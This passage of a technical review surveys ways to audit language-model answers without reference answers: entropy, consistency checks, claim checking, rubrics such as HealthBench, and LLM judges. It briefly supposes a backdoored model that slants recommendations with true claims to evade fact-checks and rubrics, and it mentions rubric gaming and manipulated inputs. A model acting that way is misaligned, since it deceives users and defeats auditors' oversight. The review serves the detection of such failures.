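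Half of a model's answers to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" might be "anagram" and half "dyslexia", for an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the answer is always "anagram" when the question mentions a word game and always "dyslexia" when it mentions a learning disability, the entropy within each version is 0, and the wording of the question explains all the variety.

Clarifying the question works less well for requests like "Name a good novel". "Name a good historical novel" is clearer but still has many good answers, and the method would treat the remaining variety in the model's answers as a lack of knowledge.

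Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, instead estimate the probability *a* that a question has several plausible answers. They train one error predictor for ordinary questions and another for ambiguous ones, and combine them:

error score = (1 − a) · E(ordinary) + a · E(ambiguous)

This raised the prediction rejection ratio of some uncertainty measures by more than 0.10, but the training requires answers already marked right or wrong. The estimate of *a* is also unreliable. On one collection of ambiguous questions, semantic entropy identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, while a classifier using the model's activations reached 0.73.

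When a question was ambiguous, the error rate was about the same whether the semantic entropy was high or low. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from identifying ambiguous questions and ignoring the entropy on them. This prevents false alarms on the ten novels, but it does little to help the auditor find a bad recommendation among them.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives each question two scores, one for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty. A high aleatoric score and a low epistemic one should mean that the model can give more than one reasonable answer. Auditors need this distinction, but TruthfulQA, one of the collections used to test the method, has a reference answer for every question, so it does not directly test the method on requests like the one for a novel.

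### When the model repeats its mistake

Low entropy can also be misleading, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. The questions in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions, which models often learn from human writing and state with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers on this test and 0.060 for right ones. Despite this difference, entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58.

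Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question the model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an error the model repeats every time has an entropy of about zero.

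Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that most current methods measure whether a model agrees with itself, not whether it is right.

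A second model can help, because different models often repeat different mistakes. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

On open-ended tasks, agreement between answers may reflect only the model's habits. Jiang and colleagues compared queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers with queries that seemed more restricted. Across 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.80 for the first group and 0.84 for the second, so responses were only slightly more varied when many more answers were reasonable. Low semantic entropy can't distinguish habit from tampering, because it is 0 both for a model that names the same novel ten times and for a tampered model that recommends the same laptop every time.

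### Questions whose answers must fit together

A model that repeats a mistake may still contradict it when the auditor asks a related question. Software testers use the term metamorphic testing for checking whether related outputs are consistent. The connection that must hold between the outputs is a metamorphic relation. For example, a web search for "X or Y" should return at least as many results as a search for X.

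Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Many more relations are possible, and the developers of the testing tool *LLMORPH* (2026) have collected 191.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to questions that people cannot mark. They write a relation as

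P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

If P is true of the questions, Q must be true of the correct answers. So if P holds but the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning an election by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. At least one forecast is wrong, but logic does not show which, since either lowering the second to 0.40 or raising the first to 0.50 would remove the contradiction. Choosing between these corrections requires evidence about the election.

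If the model had given 0.50 and 0.40 instead, the relation would hold, but the answers could still be wrong. The candidate might have almost no chance of winning, for example. Satisfying the relation rules out only one particular contradiction between the answers.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and no person can say what the exact score should be. But if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, about 180, the scores differed by more than 0.5. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large contradictions than random sampling.

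In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it denied bail but granted it when the same suspect's criminal record was made worse. People disagree about who should get bail, but few would argue that an extra crime should improve a suspect's chances. How two answers should relate can therefore be much less controversial than the answers themselves, which makes this kind of check useful when competent people disagree.

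### Forecasts that guarantee someone a profit

Forecasts suit these checks well, because nobody knows the right answer until later but the rules of probability apply immediately. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and gives 0.45 to the event not happening. If the model treated its probabilities as fair prices, a trader could sell it two tickets:

- One ticket costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the event happens.
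- The other costs 0.45 and pays 1 if it does not.

The trader collects 1.15 and pays out exactly 1 whatever happens, for a sure profit of 0.15.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a measure on such profits. In their version, the price moves as the trader bets. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

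V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This gives about 0.024 for 0.70 and 0.45. The contradiction is the same size as before, but the number is smaller than 0.15 because the betting rules are different. The formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Both totals are off by 0.10, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. A forecaster fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01.

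Paleka and colleagues tried ten checks on a range of forecasters. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed four of them on questions from prediction markets. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between violations of the check and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). A high positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

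| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Both versions get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check looks like a good guide to accuracy, but the negation check's correlation with accuracy is positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. There were few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, so even the high correlations are weak evidence that, among equally capable models, the more consistent ones are more accurate.

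Later models still contradict themselves, though simple contradictions may have become rarer. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two basic consistency checks, perhaps because these compared possible outcomes of the same event. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions and found incoherent forecasts. Betting against these forecasts would have guaranteed a profit averaging about 0.2% of the amount staked, and at least 1% on six occasions. Rounding could have produced a profit of at most 0.005%.

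Forcing a model to be consistent does not seem to make it much better at forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts from GPT-4o mini to satisfy a consistency check, violations of that check fell, but accuracy and performance on other checks did not reliably improve. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, the share of serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of serious rewording failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

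Improving a model's accuracy may make it more consistent than rewarding consistency directly would. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced contradictions, even though consistency was not the goal. Rewarding consistency alone could produce a useless forecaster, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes both the negation check and the rewording check.

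### Relations for free text

Relations that must hold between two pieces of advice are harder to find. Rewording a request should not change the quality of the reply, but it may change its content, as with the "David" and "John" replies of Sun and colleagues' dialogue model. A sound relation has to hold for every pair of acceptable answers, and an open-ended task may have few such relations.

The auditor can partly get around this by asking closed questions about an open-ended reply. Suppose a model advises the man whose girlfriend is buying a house to pay half the deposit. The auditor can describe the same couple in a new conversation and ask whether it would be unwise for him to pay half. If the model answers yes, it has contradicted itself, and at least one of its replies needs another look. If it answers no, the replies are consistent but may both be mistaken. Such contradictions are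 also less decisive than contradictions between probabilities, because "unwise" is vague and a small difference in the description could justify a different reply.

Some relations apply to groups of replies instead of single ones. For example, a model should treat matching requests about two political parties alike, but one pair of replies can differ by chance, so checking this requires many replies.

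### Six signals on manipulated inputs

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested whether six signals that require no labels can detect inputs manipulated to change a model's answer. Their model, Laya, chooses from a list of named options and writes no text. Three signals measured the model's uncertainty. The other three measured how much its answer shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the options, deleted the option names from the input, or removed one sentence at a time.

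The table gives the AUROC of four signals for a version of Laya with extra training.

| Signal | Inputs with misleading sentences | Inputs with altered characters or filler text |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability for the chosen option | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Reversing the options | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Deleting the option names | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Removing one sentence | 0.71 | 0.66 |

No signal detected both kinds of manipulation well. Deleting the option names worked best on misleading sentences but was no better than chance on altered characters. Uncertainty did poorly on misleading sentences, which often left the model confident. In one group of successful attacks, the median probability of the wrong answer was 0.97.

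The thresholds did not carry over to new tasks either. Khan and P set them so that 5% of harmless inputs would raise an alarm, then applied them to an unfamiliar list of options and to text in other languages. The false-alarm rate there was between 8% and 18%, depending on the signal. Deleting the option names worked best, raising alarms on 8% of harmless inputs and detecting about two-thirds of successful attacks. If one input in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about one in 120 of its alarms would be real. With the original version of Laya, the false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 15%, so an auditor cannot assume that a threshold will be off by the same amount each time.

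These checks would be harder to use on free text. A request for advice has no option names to delete and no list to reverse, so the auditor could not use the signal that worked best on misleading sentences. The auditor could still remove one sentence at a time, but some sentences should change the advice, such as one saying that the couple plan to marry next year.

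## Splitting an answer into parts that can be checked

Even when a question has no single correct answer, a reply to it can contain statements that can be checked. For example, advice to the man whose girlfriend is buying a house might mention that, in England, living together does not by itself make him a part-owner, which a lawyer could confirm. An auditor can therefore split a reply into parts, check each one and combine the results. The parts may be factual claims, reasoning steps, or items on a list of what a good reply should contain.

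### Checking claims against evidence

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for claim checking in 2023 with a method called FActScore. It takes a reply and a source of evidence, such as Wikipedia, and works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. The checker looks up evidence for each claim.
3. A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

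The output is the supported share:

factual precision = supported claims / all extracted claims

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2024, runs a web search for each claim instead of using a fixed source. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how several later systems changed the steps. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it should skip an opinion such as "it's fair to help". DnDScore rewrites claims to make sense on their own, because nobody can look up "he moved there in 1990" without knowing who "he" is. FaStFact skips some searches when the model is confident about a claim, which saves time but is risky because models can be confident about common misconceptions.

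The extraction step seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 replies. Only one claim misstated the reply it came from, and another 13 were hard to understand without the surrounding text.

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that even when the model extracts claims faithfully, the score depends on how finely it splits the text. Suppose a reply has one true sentence and one false one. If the model extracts one claim from each, the score is 50%. If it extracts five claims from the true sentence and one from the false one, the score is 83%.

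Deciding whether a claim is true is harder than extracting it. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore collection and agreed on 73% of them. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with each student slightly more often (76.5% and 77%) than they agreed with each other. This does not show how often the model was right, because the students must have made many mistakes.

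*Peerify* (2026) compares automated labels with a human consensus, which should contain fewer careless errors. The labels matched on 271 of 300 (90%) claims from peer reviews. About 20 of the 29 mismatches differed by only one step, such as "supported" versus "partially supported".

News reports were harder. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed on how strictly to judge the wording. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Some of a claim checker's apparent errors are therefore mistakes in the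 labels used to score it.

### Tracing which steps support which

A reply can state its facts correctly and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, look for such gaps in a model's written reasoning. Their method takes the question and the reasoning, without any outside evidence, and labels every step:

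1. It splits the reasoning into segments at punctuation marks. The question, with any background such as a patient's notes, counts as segment S₁.
2. It pairs each later segment with possible premises, which are single earlier segments or sets of two. A language model that sees only the premises and the segment decides whether they establish it, make it plausible, contradict it or do none of these.
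3. It keeps the links where the premises establish the segment. It keeps a weaker "plausible" link only if the nearest premise is less than three segments back.
4. It searches backwards from each segment. One set of premises is enough to support a segment, but every premise in the set must itself trace back to S₁.

A segment is "supported" if the search reaches S₁. It is "unsupported" if it has links but none leads back to S₁. It is an "orphan" if it has no usable links. The audit flags unsupported and orphan segments, along with any that the premises contradict.

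In one real case, a young patient had recovered from testicular pain but had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model recommended reassurance and monitoring. The audit traced this advice to two earlier segments, one about the enlarged veins and the other with the claim that an emergency was unlikely. It found no support for that claim, so it flagged the recommendation.

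Physicians also rejected the recommendation, so the audit reached the right verdict, but their reason was different. They had accepted the statement that an emergency was unlikely, but they wanted follow-up scans and further checks on how the patient urinated.

The full test used 305 segments from 40 such cases. Physicians accepted 160 segments and marked the other 145 as wrong, vague or only partly true. The table compares the audit with models that judged each segment directly.

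| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit using GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B judging directly | 21% | 5% |
| Audit using Qwen3-30B | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B judging directly | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging directly | 41% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini judging directly | 43% | 18% |

Kohli and colleagues summarise each method with a balanced F1, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

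balanced F1 = 2d(1 − f) / (d + 1 − f)

Four open-weight models scored 0.55 to 0.58 with the audit and 0.08 to 0.37 when they judged directly. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.57 and 0.56 as direct judges. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the audit is more reliable than direct judging.

Flagging segments by tossing a coin would score 0.50, so the audit is only slightly better than chance on this measure. With GPT-OSS-120B, it flagged about 93 problem segments and 76 good ones, so 55% of its flags were correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged about 59 problem segments and 16 good ones, so 79% were correct. A reviewer with limited time would probably be better off with Claude's flags, even though Claude missed more problems.

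The audit did better on Olympiad mathematics, with a best balanced F1 of 0.68, although the best direct judge reached 0.72. The audit marked 38% to 46% of the medical segments as orphans, compared with 26% to 32% of the mathematical ones. This is probably because mathematical proofs usually state what each step depends on, while medical reasoning also relies on general knowledge, such as what the absence of fever suggests, which may not appear in the earlier text.

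A false premise can also pass the audit. If the model misreads the patient's notes in a plausible way and then reasons correctly from the mistake, the later steps still count as "supported". The audit is therefore more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for judging whether its conclusion is right.

Formal logic can check steps more strictly when they are simple enough to translate into it. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses logic solvers on puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, a model reasons that zumpuses are dull and therefore cannot be cold, but no premise connects dullness with temperature. A solver probably could not check a step like "since you plan to marry, helping with the deposit is reasonable", because that depends on what the couple consider reasonable.

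### Scoring against a written list

Rubrics can cover what a reply leaves out as well as what it contains. The main example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and built 5,000 health conversations, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

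For each conversation, physicians write criteria for a good final reply and give each one between −10 and 10 points. A criterion might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and subtract them for recommending a dangerous drug. A grader model then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The grader was originally GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that its macro F1 against physicians' verdicts, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. The grader agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians.

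The best models now gain little on the original HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 58.3 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 56.5 for GPT-5.5, and describes the test as approaching a "noise ceiling". These scores are adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet criteria. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9. The order of the two models therefore depends on how much OpenAI penalises length, which is a judgement about what users want rather than about medicine.

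OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on it, while doctors who wrote their own replies with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at meeting the benchmark's criteria, but part of the gap could come from doctors leaving out points in the rubric that they considered unnecessary.

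### One question, two rankings

Suppose the man whose girlfriend is buying a house lives in England and gets one of these two invented replies.

**Reply A:** "Yes, it's fair to help, since you'll both live there. A bigger deposit usually brings a lower mortgage rate. House prices in England are higher than they were twenty years ago. The lender will probably ask you to sign a letter saying your money is a gift."

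**Reply B:** "Yes, it's fair to help, but without an agreement you may own no share of the house. A solicitor can record your share in writing before you pay, so you both know what happens if you split up before the wedding. Once you've lived together for two years, the law will treat you as married anyway."

A claim checker would skip the opinion in Reply A and find evidence for the other three sentences, so Reply A would score 100%. It might extract three claims from Reply B: that he may own no share without an agreement, that a solicitor can record one, and that the law treats couples as married after two years. The third claim is a common myth in England, so Reply B would score 67%.

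Now suppose a family lawyer has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that he may own no share of the house | 10 | not met | met |
| Suggests a written agreement before he pays | 8 | not met | met |
| Covers what happens if the couple separate | 6 | not met | met |
| Answers whether it is fair to help | 4 | met | met |
| Urges him to pay before he has thought it over | −8 | not met | not met |

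Reply A earns 4 of the 28 positive points (14%) and Reply B earns all 28, so the rubric ranks Reply B higher, while the claim checker ranks Reply A higher.

Reply B is probably the better advice, since it warns him about the main risk. But its last sentence could persuade him that he does not need the agreement, and the reply still gets full marks because the lawyer did not think to include the myth in the rubric.

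### Planting errors to test the checks

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss errors of this kind in medicine. They took replies that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two similar tests, and had another model insert one error into each. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missing safety advice. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench replies, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change a patient's diagnosis or care.

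The most common result was a tie between the original reply and the altered one. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. Farrow and colleagues calculated an AUROC by comparing each altered reply with its own original and counting a tie as half. It was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench.

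The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed. Farrow and colleagues confirmed this on a separate set of true and false medical answers with very specific rubrics. When they removed the criteria that checked particular facts, the share of ties on the hardest cases rose from 4% to 39%. But a rubric author cannot list every number that a reply might get wrong. Dosage errors were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed these errors agreed that they mattered.

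Adding criteria for known types of error helped the grader catch some of those types. In one test, it caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. However, it also rejected real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

Claim checking caught many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs of replies with tied rubric scores. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found that claim unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it detected about 78% of the errors overall. It was especially good at detecting invented evidence and wrong doses.

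It also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right. But even a very accurate checker would flag many good replies if they were long. Suppose it wrongly flags 4% of true claims, independently of each other, and a reply contains 20 claims that are all true. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

An auditor who rejected every reply with a flagged claim would therefore reject more than half of these fully accurate replies. Sending only the flagged claims to a person would make more sense, because a person could check a dose much faster than a full page of advice.

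### True statements that mislead

Farrow and colleagues did not include omissions in the SAFE test, since a claim checker can only check claims that a reply makes. A reply consisting of one true sentence has a factual precision of 100%, however much it leaves out. A rubric can detect an omission, but only if its author expected the missing point.

Presenting facts selectively can be worse than saying too little. The lender in Reply A will probably ask for a letter saying that the money is a gift. The reply does not mention that such letters usually also say that the giver has no claim on the house. Each sentence in the reply is accurate, but together they make the payment look safer than it is.

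An attacker could use true claims to slant an answer. A model with a backdoor that favours one brand of laptop could truthfully mention that brand's long battery life and its rivals' worst reviews. Each claim would pass a fact-check, and the answer would satisfy a rubric that asked for a clear recommendation with reasons. A criterion requiring equal attention to each brand's faults might catch the slant, but the rubric's author would have to suspect this kind of problem beforehand.

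An answer can also be wrong in how it combines true statements. "The bridge collapsed because the engineers used cheap steel" contains two claims that may both be true even if the collapse had another cause. A claim checker that drops the word "because" would miss the error.

Similarly, isotretinoin treats severe acne effectively but can cause serious birth defects. If a model recommends it to a pregnant woman because she has severe acne, each fact it states may be correct. Kohli and colleagues' audit could find that her acne supports the recommendation, and would flag the advice only if the model labelling the links marked her pregnancy as a reason against it.

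### Whose idea of a good answer

A rubric also contains its author's opinions. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria that HealthBench physicians had agreed to use across many conversations. By majority vote, the models labeled about 70% as normative, meaning they concerned what a reply should do rather than whether a fact was correct. For example, a criterion that a reply should ask for more information before giving advice reflects a view about how cautious a doctor should be, and qualified doctors can disagree about that. The 70% figure is rough because the models agreed with each other only moderately.

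With a rubric, people can at least see what they disagree about. Someone who thinks the family lawyer is too suspicious can object to the ten points for the ownership warning, propose four instead and recalculate both scores. If a judge model gave Reply A six out of ten with no breakdown, it would be much harder to tell which opinion to dispute.

This advantage depends on somebody reading the criteria. Reading all 48,562 in HealthBench at one a minute would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Readers will also find it easier to dispute a listed criterion than to notice a missing one.

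Developers can also train a model to meet the criteria. Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to score well on rubrics made its replies more complete but less accurate. A model trained this way could learn to include every warning the lawyer asked for while getting more of the unlisted facts wrong, and an auditor using the same rubric would see the score rise.

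## Using a model as judge without a reference answer

Writing a rubric requires knowing in advance what a good reply should contain. An auditor without a rubric can give a judge model the request and the reply and ask how good the reply is. In a single rating, the judge receives one reply and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a verdict, such as "acceptable". In a pairwise comparison, it receives two replies to the same request and picks the better one.

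A pairwise comparison only ranks the replies. If two replies both tell the man whose girlfriend is buying a house that he will automatically own half of it, one of them still wins. An auditor who has to accept or reject a particular reply therefore needs a rating of that reply on its own.

Judge models are cheap to run, and their verdicts often match people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early experiment in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. How far an auditor can rely on them depends on the cases where they disagree with people, and especially on whether their errors tend to go in the same direction.

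### Ratings near the top of the scale

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled 5,000 prompts from a public collection that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply. Twelve judge models rated each reply ten times, on a scale from 1 to 5 and again on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges chose tokens partly at random, so a reply could get a different score each time.

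Even for the steadiest judges, only 70% to 80% of ratings matched the score the judge gave that reply most often. For the least steady, 40% to 50% did. Scores were also high. On the ten-point scale, two of the largest judges gave the rejected replies an average of between 7 and 8, which left little room for the preferred replies to score higher.

Scores this close together produce many ties. On the five-point scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two replies in 42.5%, while another judge, InternLM, tied them in 69%. The ten-point scale cut ties to 27% for Llama and 34% for InternLM. GPT-4 chose the preferred replies, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well these judges agree with people, but the ties and the instability would be a problem whoever had chosen them.

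Girrbach and colleagues propose reading the score from inside the judge instead of from its written answer. The simplest version uses the probability p(n) that the judge assigns to each possible score n:

score = Σₙ n · p(n)

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to scores of 7, 8 and 9 for one reply, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The most likely written score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.8 and 8.2. These averages are the same on every run because the method involves no sampling.

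A second version scores the reply by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether it is good. A third trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from the judge's activations. The first two versions matched ordinary ten-point ratings at picking the preferred reply, or beat them by up to five percentage points on average. The probability of "yes" was worse at reproducing graded ratings, because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Probes helped with judges whose probabilities were unreliable, but they need training examples that somebody has already rated.

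These repairs make a judge's scores steadier and reduce ties, but they do much less to correct its confident mistakes. If the judge confidently treats an invented study as real, the weighted score will be too high every time.

### Order, length and familiar writing

Pairwise comparisons avoid the crowded scale but introduce position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to swap the two replies and ask again. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge compared replies in four languages. In Swahili it was 66% accurate but chose the same reply after a swap only 48% of the time. An auditor can ask in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, but that would have meant discarding more than half of the Swahili comparisons.

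Repeating the question in the same order does not reveal position bias, because the order influences the verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two judges already in commercial use had severe position bias even though their repeat reliability was above 0.95, meaning they gave nearly the same verdicts every time.

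Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, because two raters who choose at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chat comparisons, the judges' kappa was 33 to 41 points below their raw agreement. A judge with 80% agreement would therefore have a kappa of 0.39 to 0.47.

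Judges' preference for long replies may be less of a problem than commonly thought. Norman and colleagues measured an effect below 0.011 for every judge, although they used only one set of instructions. The *BabelJudge* results suggest that the preference varies by language, since padding a reply with redundant text fooled the judge in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones.

Judges also favour their own writing, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links this to how familiar a text is to the judge. The effect was small in *GPBam*, a benchmark of German law exams by Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026). Three models marked essays by 32 models, including their own. Correcting for self-preference lowered the three judges' own results by 1.6 to 2.7 points out of 100, and those of other models from the same developers by at most 0.6 points.

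### Passing answers that only sound right

For an auditor, a judge's most dangerous error is accepting a bad reply. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Overall accuracy hides this weakness when most outputs are good. If 95% of outputs are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of the correct ones and rejects 25% of the wrong ones is right about 92% of the time, even though it misses three out of four bad outputs.

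In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran judges in three languages with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges passed too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where people had marked the same answers, the reversed verdicts generally matched the human ones. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them.

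The judge is probably generous because it does not know the answer. According to *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a reference agree closely with experts only on questions that the judges can answer themselves. A judge that does not know which protein variant sotorasib targets can only assess a reply by how plausible it sounds.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which even expert knowledge would not have helped the judge. Someone wanted to know what people usually pay to build an upper storey onto their home. An assistant looked up three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it found that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

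A more expensive judge did not make up for missing documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims about supplied documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

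### When the judge ignores the reference

Supplying a reference answer may not fix a judge that is too generous without one, because the judge may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge's instructions were to mark answers against the supplied reference, so it should have accepted "Lehmann" and rejected "Buffon".

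The table shows how often five of the 13 judges gave the verdict the reference required on a set of science questions. The replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person or place.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
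| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the replacement reference. When the replacement was the answer the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but failed when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem, and larger size alone did not solve it. But GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 resisted it much better than the other judges, so the problem may be much smaller in newer judges. Replacing references at random is also an extreme test, because some of the replacements were absurd. When the replacements were plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell only to 77.1%. The problem matters most when the reference is right and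 the judge's knowledge is out of date, such as after a change in the law.

### When the reference is one good answer among many

Following the reference too closely can be just as harmful. Kumar and colleagues showed this with news summaries, which are open-ended because good summaries of the same article can select different facts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 632 sentences from such summaries to check for errors, 320 of which contained one, and varied only the other material they provided. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

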